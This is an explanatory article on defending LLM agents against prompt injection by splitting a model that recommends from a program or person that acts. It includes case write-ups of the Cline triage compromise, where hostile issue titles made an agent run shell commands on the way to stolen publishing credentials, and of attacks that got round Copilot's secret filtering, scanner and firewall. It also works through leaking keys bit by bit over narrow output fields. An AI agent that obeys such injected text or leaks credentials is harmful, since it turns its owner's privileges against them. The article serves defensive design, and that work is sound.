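# Separating AI recommendation from action when the input is untrusted

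## Why untrusted input and privilege are dangerous together

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text. Developers now connect them to tools, which are programs the model can call to search a mailbox, edit a file or send a message. An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. Many agents spend much of their time reading untrusted input, which here means any content an attacker could have written or altered, such as emails, web pages and bug reports from the public. These agents often also hold privilege, meaning they can read protected data or change state in ways that the person who wrote the input cannot. A stranger who gets an agent to follow instructions hidden in an email can use that privilege without breaking into anything.

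One way to guard against this is to let the model that reads the untrusted text only recommend actions, and have a fixed program or a person decide whether to take them. Both the problem and this safeguard are older than language models, although language models have made the problem harder in one respect.

### One sequence of text

An agent receives standing instructions from its operator, the developer or company that runs the system, and a request from the user. The software around the model joins these into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. When the task requires a web page, the software fetches the page and appends its text to the same sequence. When the model calls a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the result and runs the model again. After a few rounds, the sequence contains the operator's rules, the user's request and text written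 by a stranger.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts LLM agents, which take all their input as one sequence of text, with ordinary programs, which keep separate interfaces for different kinds of input. Developers put markers between the parts of the sequence, but the markers are also text. The model processes them together with everything else, so an outsider's sentences can pass for the operator's.

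The weakness is hard to remove because it comes from the trait that makes the models useful. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that people value these models for following instructions in plain language, and that the models follow such instructions wherever they occur in the input. They cannot reliably rank them by origin. Telling a model to disregard any orders in a web page will often work, but its output varies from one run to the next, and an attacker can rephrase the orders in endless ways and may need only one success.

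Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, coined the term prompt injection for this in 2022. Here it means text in a model's input that makes the model follow the text's author instead of its operator or user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text where the model will later read it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. Wang and colleagues add a supply-chain variety, in which the attacker poisons training data or a reference database. Indirect injection is the main worry for agents, since an attacker can take control even when the operator and user are both honest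 and careful.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a carelessly written program pastes the text from a web form directly into a query, a visitor can type SQL into the form and the database will execute it. In both attacks, someone supplies data and the system treats it as an instruction.

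David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, chiefly because of the remedy it suggests. A database engine has a real boundary between instructions, which it carries out, and data, which it stores or compares. Programmers stop SQL injection by enforcing that boundary. With a parameterised query, the engine cannot interpret a visitor's text as a command. A language model has no such boundary. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and its processing does not inherently separate them into instructions and data. Developers can train a model to give priority to the operator's part of the text, mark the outside part, or scan it for suspicious phrases. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. They make a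 successful attack less likely, but he advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection outright.

His conclusion that the problem may never be fully fixed is a judgement, and he presents it as one. Nobody has shown that a future model could not keep the two kinds of text apart. But the evidence so far supports him. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a study in which researchers tailored attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them more than nine times in ten. The NCSC has also grown more pessimistic. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the agency suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the SQL injection of the future. David C now fears a worse version of that history. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after databases had become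 a core part of many websites, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made it rare.

If no fix inside the model is available, designers have to limit what a deceived model can do. David C proposes that they think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of treating prompt injection as code injection.

### The confused deputy

The phrase "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

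One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. The compiler was allowed to write there, so it overwrote the bills.

Hardy found no faulty line in the code that wrote the output. That code had been correct until the staff added the licence. The compiler ran with authority from both the customer and the company, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. The staff first let it switch between them, but soon found applications that needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both designate a file and authorise its use. A customer would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name, and could give it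 only tokens the customer already had.

An agent that reads its owner's email is in the same position as the compiler. It acts with the owner's authority, but the sender of a message partly determines what it does. Engineers could rebuild the compiler to keep the two authorities separate, but a model has no internal means of separating them. David C therefore tells designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He adds that a language model may be the wrong choice if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

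### Dividing the program

Engineers had long built systems around components they did not trust. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduced for a university course on computer security. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. (Their list also has an entry for "separation of privilege", but it refers to a lock that needs two keys, like a bank's deposit box, and has little to do with the technique of similar name below.)

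Least privilege alone does not help a program that needs high privileges for a small part of its work. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) addresses this problem in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to a computer over a network. The OpenSSH server receives data from anyone who connects, before they log in, and it used to process that data with full control of the machine. A single programming error in the code that parsed the data could give a stranger the same control.

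Privilege separation divides the program into two processes. An unprivileged child handles all the network traffic, while a small monitor keeps the privilege and only answers the child's requests. At each stage of a login, the monitor checks every request against a short table of those permitted at that stage, and shuts down if one is invalid. The child also has no direct access to secrets. For instance, it never obtains the server's private key and can only request that the monitor produce a signature with it.

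Provos and colleagues assumed that an attacker had taken complete control of the child process and asked what the attacker could then do. They did not claim to have made the child harder to attack. After they divided OpenSSH, about two thirds of its code ran without special privilege. Several known vulnerabilities no longer led to control of the machine, including one in an outside compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found. The attacker could still send malformed requests in the hope of causing an error in the monitor, open connections to other machines on the local network, or use up the server's resources.

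Agent developers have been slow to adopt the idea. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined four popular open-source agents that run on users' own machines, including one designed for security. All four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared sequence and enforced file-access limits at the same privilege level as input handling, much as if OpenSSH's unprivileged child process, rather than its monitor, kept the table of permitted requests.

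### Two rules for spotting the combination

Two short rules help developers recognise a dangerous agent before they build it. Willison published the first, the "lethal trifecta", in June 2025. An agent has the trifecta if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data. Exposure to untrusted content includes any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model. Loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click can be enough to send data out. Willison cites a tool that connected agents to the code-hosting site GitHub and had all three properties. It could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed code changes containing the private material. He advises people who assemble their own set of tools to avoid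 the combination altogether.

The trifecta is a rule about theft. An agent that deletes its owner's files on a stranger's orders has sent nothing to anyone, and the rule does not cover it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, took up the trifecta and widened it. Until research provides a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent "must satisfy no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

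- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three within the same context window should not run autonomously. Meta requires such an agent to be supervised at minimum, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. Developers can restrict A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders. They can remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. They can restrict C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Restricting C still lets the assistant write messages, but it no longer has sole control over sending them.

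The rule also draws on one from the security team of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. According to Willison (2025) in *Chromium Docs*, the team has told programmers since 2019 to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Chromium generally refuses code that has all three. Programmers can comply by rewriting the code in a safer language, which removes the kind of error that lets input take control. If David C is right, builders of agents have no safer language to move to, so they must give up either the untrustworthy input or the high privilege.

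Willison welcomed Meta's rule because it covered changes of state, but he objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs combined with the power to change state. He argued that this pair can do harm even if the agent has no access to private systems or sensitive data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B, the property missing from that pair, covers any sensitive system, private or not. On this reading, an agent without B may write and communicate freely only where nothing important depends on it, as in a tightly closed test environment. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram but left the wording of the three properties as Willison had quoted it.

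Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent but harder to apply. If B includes every system that matters, then an agent that can change anything important has B by definition, and the main difficulty is deciding which systems matter. Suppose an agent reads public bug reports and can close them. Developers who look only for private data will find two properties and let it run, but on Ayzenberg's reading it may well have all three. It is easier to check whether the agent can read or change anything that whoever wrote the text could not. David C recommends a rule of this kind, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose information it processes.

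### Recommender, channel and actor

Applied strictly, that rule would stop an agent from doing anything for its owner that a stranger could not do unaided. The separated design keeps some of the agent's usefulness by applying the rule to the model and leaving the privilege elsewhere. The recommender is the model that reads the untrusted input and proposes a label, a value or an action, but cannot carry it out. The actor is the fixed program or the person that holds the privilege and decides whether to carry out a recommendation. The recommendation channel is everything that passes from the recommender to the actor, and it can be as narrow as one label from a list or as wide as free text or code. The recommender corresponds to OpenSSH's unprivileged child and the actor to its monitor. In its security advice to businesses, OpenAI likewise says that authorisation controls have to stay effective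 even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

One example is an assistant for a public repository of a software project's source code. Anybody can open an issue, a short text that reports a fault or asks for a feature, and busy projects receive more issues than their maintainers can sort. The assistant reads each new issue and proposes labels, a priority, a reply to its author, and an older issue that the new one may duplicate.

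The quickest way to build an issue-triage tool is to give the model an access token for the repository and ask it to deal with each issue. The same agent then reads a stranger's text and holds the token, so the worst case is whatever the token permits, which might include changing the source code. In the divided version, the recommender receives the issue and the list of labels, has no token or tools, and returns four fields, including proposed labels and a draft reply. A short program with no model in it holds a token that can do little more than set labels, and it applies a proposed label only if that label is on the list. A maintainer reads the reply before it is posted.

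Hidden instructions in an issue can still take full control of the recommender. However cleverly the attacker writes them, they cannot make the assistant change source code or reveal a secret, because the recommender has access to neither and cannot use the four fields to tell the program to do either. This protection would fail if the channel carried commands that the program ran unchecked, since the model would then effectively have the token again.

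The attacker still has some influence over the four fields. OpenSSH's monitor could check a password against its own records, but the labelling program can check a label only against the list of permitted values. It can confirm that "low priority" is on the list, but not that the issue deserves it, because that depends on the issue, which the attacker wrote. Strangers can't normally set priorities, so the design also gives back a small, fixed amount of the privilege it took from the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whom Willison quotes, say that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. A wrong label on one issue probably meets that requirement, but a label that starts an automatic software release would not. The reply is harder to judge because a stranger may have shaped its wording, it would go out under the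 project's name, and the first person it could mislead is the maintainer who has to approve it.

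## Finding where untrusted input meets privilege

Many teams that need this separation already have an assistant running. Before they can split it, they have to find every place where untrusted text can reach a privilege. An audit lists every input and who can write to it, lists every privilege the model can use, and traces each path between the two. The lists are easy to leave incomplete because a model often has inputs and privileges that aren't listed in its configuration.

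Much of the public evidence comes from GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a repository when something happens there, such as when someone opens an issue. Maintainers define the jobs in a workflow file, and GitHub runs each one on a temporary machine. AI companies now publish ready-made components, known as actions, that add a language model to these jobs.

### Inputs, privileges and paths

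In issue triage, the issue's title and body are obvious untrusted inputs. Comments, commit messages and the descriptions of pull requests (code changes that contributors propose) are also untrusted, because outsiders can write them.

Files are easier to miss. Coding agents commonly take standing instructions from configuration files in the repository, which normally only maintainers can change. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attack scenarios against five workflows from four AI providers and found that the most serious weaknesses involved these files. Two of the attacks also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face. If a workflow loads files from an unmerged pull request, the agent receives the contributor's configuration as though the operator had written it. An auditor therefore has to note which version of a file the agent loads, as well as its name.

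An agent can also fetch untrusted text with its own tools. Daelman warns in *PromptPwnd* (Aikido Security, December 2025) that keeping an outsider's text out of the prompt gives little protection if the agent can look it up.

The list should also record who can start the model. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,033 actions that GitHub's marketplace or a keyword search associated with AI. Only 21 let maintainers restrict which users can trigger them. Nearly a third of the 1,033 don't call a language model, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but for most of the rest, maintainers have to add that check themselves.

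An auditor can read some privileges from the workflow file, such as the permissions of the job's GitHub token and the tools the model may call. Others are inherited privileges, which the model has only because of where it runs. Programs usually receive passwords and API keys through environment variables, named values that a program passes on to every program it starts, so a tool may hold credentials that nobody meant to give it. The job may also have network access and share storage with other jobs. Outsiders can often read a public repository's job logs, so anything printed to the log may become public. A shell, which executes typed commands, gives the model most of these privileges at once because it can run any other program with the job's authority. The auditor should record what each credential permits in practice, because its name can be misleading.

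Wang, Hou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of path from untrusted input to privilege. In Prompt-to-Agent, the attacker's text enters the prompt and steers how the agent uses the tools it already has. In Prompt-to-Script, the text shapes the model's output, which a later script acts on. Because Prompt-to-Script runs through the model's recommendation, it can remain in a system that gives the model no tools. Their program, TaintAWI, finds both kinds by tracing outsiders' text through the workflow files, into prompts and out again into later steps.

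Some paths continue through storage, where one job leaves a file that a more privileged job later reads. TaintAWI does not cover ordinary attacks of this kind on build caches. To find these paths, an auditor can start from the most damaging privilege and work backwards, checking what the job with that privilege reads and who can write to those inputs.

### The Cline triage assistant

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow that ran Anthropic's model Claude on each new issue in their repository. By default, Anthropic's GitHub Action runs only for users with write permission, but Cline's configuration turned that check off so that any GitHub user could start the model by opening an issue. The workflow pasted the issue's title into the prompt. The model could run shell commands, edit files, and search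 and fetch web pages.

To triage an issue, the assistant only had to read it, consult source code that was already public, choose labels and post a reply. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that none of this requires a shell or permission to write files. In the company's *Post-mortem* (2026), Saoud Rizwan of Cline calls the arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

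An ordinary review of permissions would still have been fairly reassuring. The workflow's GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues, but not change code. The only secret the workflow gave the model directly was an Anthropic API key. On that evidence, the worst outcome was vandalised issues and a stolen key. Willison (2026) also notes that the triage job had no access to the credentials for publishing releases.

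An attacker could reach those credentials through the build cache, where GitHub stores downloaded components so that later jobs can reuse them. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that any workflow running on a repository's default branch can read from and write to this cache, even if its file doesn't mention caching. He had noted in earlier research on the danger that this behaviour is "considered working as intended". The triage job therefore shared this cache with the job that built Cline's nightly releases, without anyone having to grant it access.

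GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. But GitHub discards the least recently used entries when a cache grows too large, and since November 2025 it has done so immediately instead of once a day. An attacker who could run code in the triage job could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine entries, then store altered files in their place. The nightly job would load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials.

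Although their names suggested they were only for nightly releases, those credentials could also publish production releases. The two marketplaces that carry Cline's editor extension issue tokens to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for nightly and production versions. On npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, a token belongs to a package, and Cline published both kinds of release under one package name.

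Working backwards from the release credentials would have revealed this path, which the token's permissions and the job's list of secrets would not have shown. The nightly release job held those credentials and loaded files from a cache that any workflow on the default branch could write to, including the triage workflow, which ran commands for strangers. Removing the triage workflow's shell access would have closed the path at its start. Keeping the cache out of the release job would also have blocked it, but an attacker could still have used the shell to steal the API key. Cline has since removed the triage workflow and stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials.

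### What is known about the theft

Khan demonstrated only the start of this path. He copied Cline's repository, supplied his own API key and changed the workflow slightly to record more detail. In every attempt, the model followed a hostile issue title and ran the code it pointed to. He inferred the remaining steps from Cline's workflow files and a cache technique he had used successfully in other disclosures. In a later update, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reproduces in part, he adds that he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

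He reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. When he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

Rizwan confirms the workflow's settings and the shared cache. He also confirms that, during that replacement, staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active, while npm's management page showed no active tokens. On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The package was identical to the previous release except for its version number and a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. By then, users had downloaded the unauthorised one roughly 4,000 times, according to StepSecurity, a company that monitors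 npm. Cline's audit found no unauthorised releases of the editor extensions. Rizwan describes the cache only as a route an attacker could use, and he does not explain how whoever published version 2.3.0 obtained the token.

How the thief got in is therefore an inference, though a good one. Khan found that several of Cline's nightly jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of a cache-poisoning tool he himself had released. He thought the triage workflow was the most obvious way in but said the point of entry was unclear.

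In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Michael Bargury describes a hostile issue he recovered from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened it on Cline's real repository on 28 January (UTC), twelve days before Khan's disclosure. Its title closely resembled those in Khan's test repository, which had been public. Bargury concludes with high confidence that this account stole the credentials and published the package. The archive is strong evidence that somebody attacked the triage assistant before the flaw became public, but weaker evidence that this account was responsible for the theft and publication, because the account had deleted the program the issue was meant to run and Bargury could not recover it.

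Snyk instead dates the exploitation to eight days after the disclosure. That fits the publication of the package, but Cline had removed the triage workflow on 9 February, so nobody could have entered through it on the 17th. If someone stole the token through that workflow, they almost certainly did so earlier. Khan also received an anonymous email on 10 February from someone who claimed to hold working npm and marketplace credentials. The AI Incident Database still lists the actor as having "reportedly" used the triage workflow, which seems appropriately cautious.

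### How common the combination is

Aikido described the dangerous configuration in the same month Cline adopted it. Daelman reports that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, and he shows it in detail in the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A model sorted issues there too, but its tools were much narrower than Cline's. It could print text and view, edit and comment on issues.

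These tools were enough to leak secrets because the job had inherited an API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token in its environment. A model that can edit a public issue can publish whatever it can read. In a private copy of the repository with test credentials, Aikido's researchers got the model to write secrets into the body of an issue. An audit that checked only for a general-purpose shell would have passed this workflow. Google fixed it within four days of Aikido's report.

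The five companies show that the problem had reached large organisations, but they give little indication of how often it occurs. Daelman notes that only some of the affected workflows were confirmed to be exploitable and that some attacks required a collaborator's permissions. Aikido also sells a scanner for these flaws.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed a similar attack on three publicly available agents. They called it Comment and Control because the attacker sends instructions and collects stolen data through GitHub. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Each agent read text from outsiders on a machine that also held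 credentials, and each could be made to reveal those credentials in a comment, a log or a proposed change.

Copilot Agent was the best protected of the three. GitHub filtered credentials out of the shell's environment, scanned the agent's changes for secrets before uploading them, and blocked most network connections. Guan explains in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) how the attack got past all three. Other processes on the machine still held the credentials that GitHub had removed from the shell. The scanner recognised secrets only in their usual form, so a disguised one passed. The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub, where the attacker wanted to send the data. A person had to assign the hostile issue to Copilot, but the instructions were in a part of the text that GitHub does not display.

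All three companies confirmed the findings and paid small rewards:

| Company | Reward | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one command and expanded its security documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Added warnings to the model's standing instructions |
| GitHub | $500 | Called it a known architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |

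Anthropic also told Guan that its action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". SecurityWeek quotes him objecting that the fixes from Google and Anthropic left the agents with more tools than their tasks required. He expects Anthropic's version to fail even after the change, but he did not attempt a full attack on it. He recommends listing the few tools, secrets and network addresses an agent needs and denying everything else, because blocking one command leaves others that do the same thing. The exposure also depends on the repository. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that start from an outsider's copy of the code, but some maintainers override this.

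Wang, Hou and colleagues come closest to measuring how common these flaws are. They ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519 possible flaws, and they confirmed 496 as exploitable under their assumptions, or about one for every 27 workflows. Of these, 343 were previously unknown, and the team prioritized reporting 187 of them. By the time they wrote the paper, maintainers had sent 26 replies and had accepted or fixed the problem in 24 of those cases.

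"Exploitable" covers a wide range of harm in that count. The paper's main example comes from OpenAI's Codex repository, where one job asks a model to choose labels for an issue and a second job applies them. The researchers treat this as vulnerable although it is close to the divided design, partly because an issue's author can influence which labels the second job applies. That is far less serious than the theft of a release token, so an audit has to record both whether a path exists and what an attacker could do through it.

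### The audit applied to the triage example

Suppose the maintainers in the running example chose a quick setup, in which a single agent with a general access token and a shell runs in GitHub Actions each time somebody opens an issue. The agent reads the new issue, the older issues it searches for duplicates, and the list of permitted labels. Any GitHub user can plant hostile text in an issue, possibly long before the agent finds it in a search. Only maintainers can change the list of labels, so the list is trusted as long as the job loads it from the main branch.

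The table follows those inputs to each privilege and compares the result with what triage requires.

| Privilege | How an outsider's text could reach it | Does triage need it? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set labels and priority | The agent calls the labelling tool | Yes | Move it to a program that accepts only listed values |
| Post a reply | The agent publishes whatever it has written | Yes | Hold the draft for a maintainer |
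| Search older issues | The search brings more outsiders' text into the model's input | Yes, to find duplicates | Limit it to reading public issues |
| Change source code | The agent uses the general access token | No | Replace the token with one that cannot write code |
| Run shell commands | The agent runs a command that the issue suggests | No | Remove the shell |
| Read credentials in the environment | A tool reads them, and a reply or log makes them public | Only the software that calls the model needs its API key | Keep credentials out of any process that runs the model's tools |
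| Write to the build cache | Code in the triage job alters files that a release job later loads | No | Run no code that the model chooses, and use no cache in release jobs |
| Connect to the wider network | A tool sends data out or fetches more hostile text | Only to reach GitHub and the model's provider | Block all other addresses |

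## Limiting what the model recommends and what the program does

After the audit, the triage assistant can propose four things: labels, a priority, a possible duplicate and a reply. Its maintainers still have to decide what form each of the recommender's proposals may take and write the program that acts on them. Both the form and the program limit what an attacker who controls the recommender can do, so the maintainers should design them assuming an attacker already controls it.

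### From one label to code

A model's recommendation is most limited when the model can only choose one option from a fixed list. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that searches a user's files for this month's invoices. It gives each file to a separate copy of the model, which can return only true or false. A hostile file can cause the model to mark it as an invoice, but a true-or-false answer can't carry a new instruction. Each copy reads only one file, so the hostile file can't change how the assistant sorts the others.

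Typed fields, which might hold a number, a date or a category, allow a somewhat wider range of output. The same researchers sketch a hiring tool that reduces each CV to entries such as years of experience, and a medical chatbot that records symptoms in a form with no open-ended answers. They conclude that the symptom form leaves no room for prompt injection, which is true as long as every field has a closed set of values. They say only that an injection is unlikely to survive when a coding agent sees outside documentation solely as a formal description of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Forty such names could add up to 1,200 characters, enough for several sentences.

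Limits on labels can loosen in the same way. GitHub Agentic Workflows is a system for running AI agents in a repository. According to *Safe Outputs*, the reference manual for part of that system, a model can attach a free-text rationale to each label it proposes, unless maintainers exclude the rationale by tightening the definition of the field. GitHub rejects unknown labels by default, but maintainers can turn on a setting that creates them. If they also permit every label that begins with "area/", the model can invent the rest of the name.

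A reference to an existing object, such as the number of an older issue, is also a choice from a list, but the object may contain text an attacker wrote. GitHub's tool for closing duplicates accepts a bare issue number, a repository name with a number, or a full web address. A triage program needs only the bare number, and it can check that the issue exists in the same repository and is older than the new one. The link to the older issue may still take readers to a page that a stranger wrote and can edit after the check. If a second agent follows the link, it also reads the stranger's text.

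Nobody can list the possible values of free text in advance. A program can shorten a reply and remove its links, but it cannot check whether the reply is true. The risk then falls on whoever reads it, who may be a customer, a maintainer or another model.

Code is the widest form because its effect depends on what the machine that runs it can do. Length is a poor guide to effect, since a short command can delete a repository while a long reply does nothing until somebody believes it. If the actor runs whatever code it receives, the recommender has all of the actor's privileges. A label can also act as a command, because some projects start automatic jobs when a particular label appears. GitHub lets maintainers block labels by pattern, such as those starting with a tilde, which projects often use as triggers. It applies blocked patterns before permitted ones, so a label that matches both is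 blocked.

Constrained decoding keeps a model's output in a set format by allowing, at each step, only tokens that keep the output valid. This makes the recommender more dependable, but the actor should still read the output, check each value and build a new request from the values alone. If the actor copies the recommender's text into a public log or passes it to another program, extra fields, or even the spacing between them, can carry unintended information.

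### How much the channel can carry

The width of a channel can be measured in bits. A choice between two options carries one bit, and a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. The hypothetical figures below illustrate the triage example. They assume 12 permitted labels in any combination, four priorities, and a duplicate field with 8,192 possible values, one of which means "none".

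| Field | Possible values | Most bits per run |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 2¹² = 4,096 | 12 |
| Priority | 4 | 2 |
| Duplicate | 2¹³ = 8,192 | 13 |
| These three fields together | 2²⁷ = 134,217,728 | 27 |
| A reply of 500 ASCII characters | 2³⁵⁰⁰ | 3,500 |

ASCII is a character set with 128 codes, so each character carries at most seven bits. A real reply would carry a little less per character because some of the codes don't print.

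Maintainers can go through the possible values of the three narrow fields and work out what the worst one would do, but they cannot do this for the reply. For example, they might find that 11 of the labels are harmless and that the twelfth notifies the whole team, and then remove the twelfth from the list.

Limiting the output to a few narrow fields protects less when the recommender can read a secret, because an attacker can collect the secret over several runs. A random access key of 36 letters and digits holds 36 × log₂ 62, or about 214 bits, since each character has 62 possibilities when capital and small letters are counted separately. A 500-character reply could contain the whole key. The three narrow fields together carry 27 bits per run, so they could leak it in eight runs. An attacker would open eight issues, read the labels, priority and duplicate that the assistant set on each,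 and put the pieces together. Even if the assistant could set only one of the 12 labels per run, 60 runs would be enough.

This leak works only if the model can read the key and the attacker can see the results. In a public repository everyone can see the results, so the maintainers have to keep the key away from the model. Narrow fields make a leak slower and perhaps more noticeable, since eight issues with odd labels might attract attention. A cap on requests doesn't prevent the leak either. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft for the same system, applies each limit to each run separately.

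Maintainers also have to account for every way the recommender can send out information, including those they did not ask for. Under the draft specification, every workflow has a tool for reporting that the agent could not finish its task, and maintainers cannot switch it off. The tool's details field holds up to 65,000 characters, and by default the system publishes the report as an issue. A workflow that seems to allow only labels therefore also has a channel that can carry thousands of times more data, although the system cleans the text first. The agent could also signal through a covert channel, which is something not intended to carry messages, such as its choice of labels or the time it takes to finish. GitHub's *Security Architecture* excludes covert channels from the threats that the design addresses.

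### Choosing an action and dropping the request

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collect six designs for agents that must handle untrusted text, and two of them apply directly to a recommender that makes a single decision. (Tasks with several dependent steps need a plan that the system fixes before it reads anything untrusted.)

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one or more actions that the developers prepared in advance, and the results never return to the model. The researchers compare it to a switch statement, which picks one of several prewritten branches in a program. A shop's chatbot, for example, might be limited to fetching a link to the customer's last order and directing the customer to the page for changing a password.

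The paper describes agents built this way as immune to prompt injection, but that depends on where the hostile text comes from. One of its examples is an assistant that manages files. The model turns the user's request into a prepared command and never reads the files, so instructions hidden in a file cannot influence it. A triage assistant has to read the hostile text to do its job, so it gets only part of the protection. A stranger cannot add an action to the list or use the result of one action to steer the next, but can still get the model to pick any action already on the list.

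The list is therefore safe only if its owners would accept an attacker choosing from it. The shop can accept this because its customers may already look up their own orders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rely on the same condition in a stricter version of the chatbot, which compares each message with a list of approved requests and carries out the closest match. They acknowledge that an attacker can manipulate the comparison, but assume that every approved request is safe to carry out. The condition is harder to meet in triage because strangers cannot normally set a priority on a project they don't belong to.

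A classifier's verdict limits an attacker only if the next component receives the verdict without the text it was about. In a weaker version of the shop's chatbot, a classifier returns a single bit saying whether a message is about furniture, and if it is, the whole message goes to the main agent. An attacker can put a furniture question and a hostile request in the same message, and the hostile request then reaches the agent with the rest of the text.

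The context-minimisation pattern removes untrusted text from the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it writes, as soon as the system has taken what it needs. In the researchers' example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and tries to talk it into a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The software then deletes the request, including the argument for a discount, and the model writes its answer from the query's results.

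How well deleting untrusted input works depends on what the software keeps. The medical chatbot passes a patient's symptoms to a doctor or a database and then explains the diagnosis. If the software deletes the patient's message but keeps the model's summary of it, the summary may still contain an injection. A doctor would probably notice a blatant one but could miss one written in invisible characters. If the software deletes the summary too, the injection cannot reach the explanation, but the model can no longer respond to anything the patient said. The structured symptom form is a compromise between keeping the summary and deleting it.

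The triage assistant's reply could follow the same pattern. One model call reads the issue and returns the labels and priority. A second call drafts the reply from those values and the project's documentation, without receiving the issue. The labels and priority together carry at most 14 bits, so an attacker can transmit no more than that through the reply, however long it is. A "bug" label might lead to a request for the version number, and a "question" label to a link to the manual.

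With this limit, the assistant can no longer answer the reporter's actual question, and it can still mislead. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers questions about a medicine by showing passages from its official leaflet. Every sentence it shows is genuine, but a hostile user can steer the selection to omit the warning about who should not take the medicine. A reply assembled from a project's own manual could likewise send someone to the wrong page.

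### How GitHub's program handles a request

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a detailed public example of an actor built this way. Maintainers describe an agent's task in a text file and list the kinds of change it may request. A compiler turns the file into ordinary GitHub Actions jobs, each with its own permissions. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the design assumes the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will abuse the channels it legitimately has.

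When someone opens an issue, one job checks whether that person may start the workflow and another cleans the issue's text. The second job turns HTML tags into visible text, including the comments that GitHub hides from human readers, and removes web addresses outside a trusted list. It leaves instructions written in plain words unchanged. Another filter can withhold content by less trusted authors from the model.

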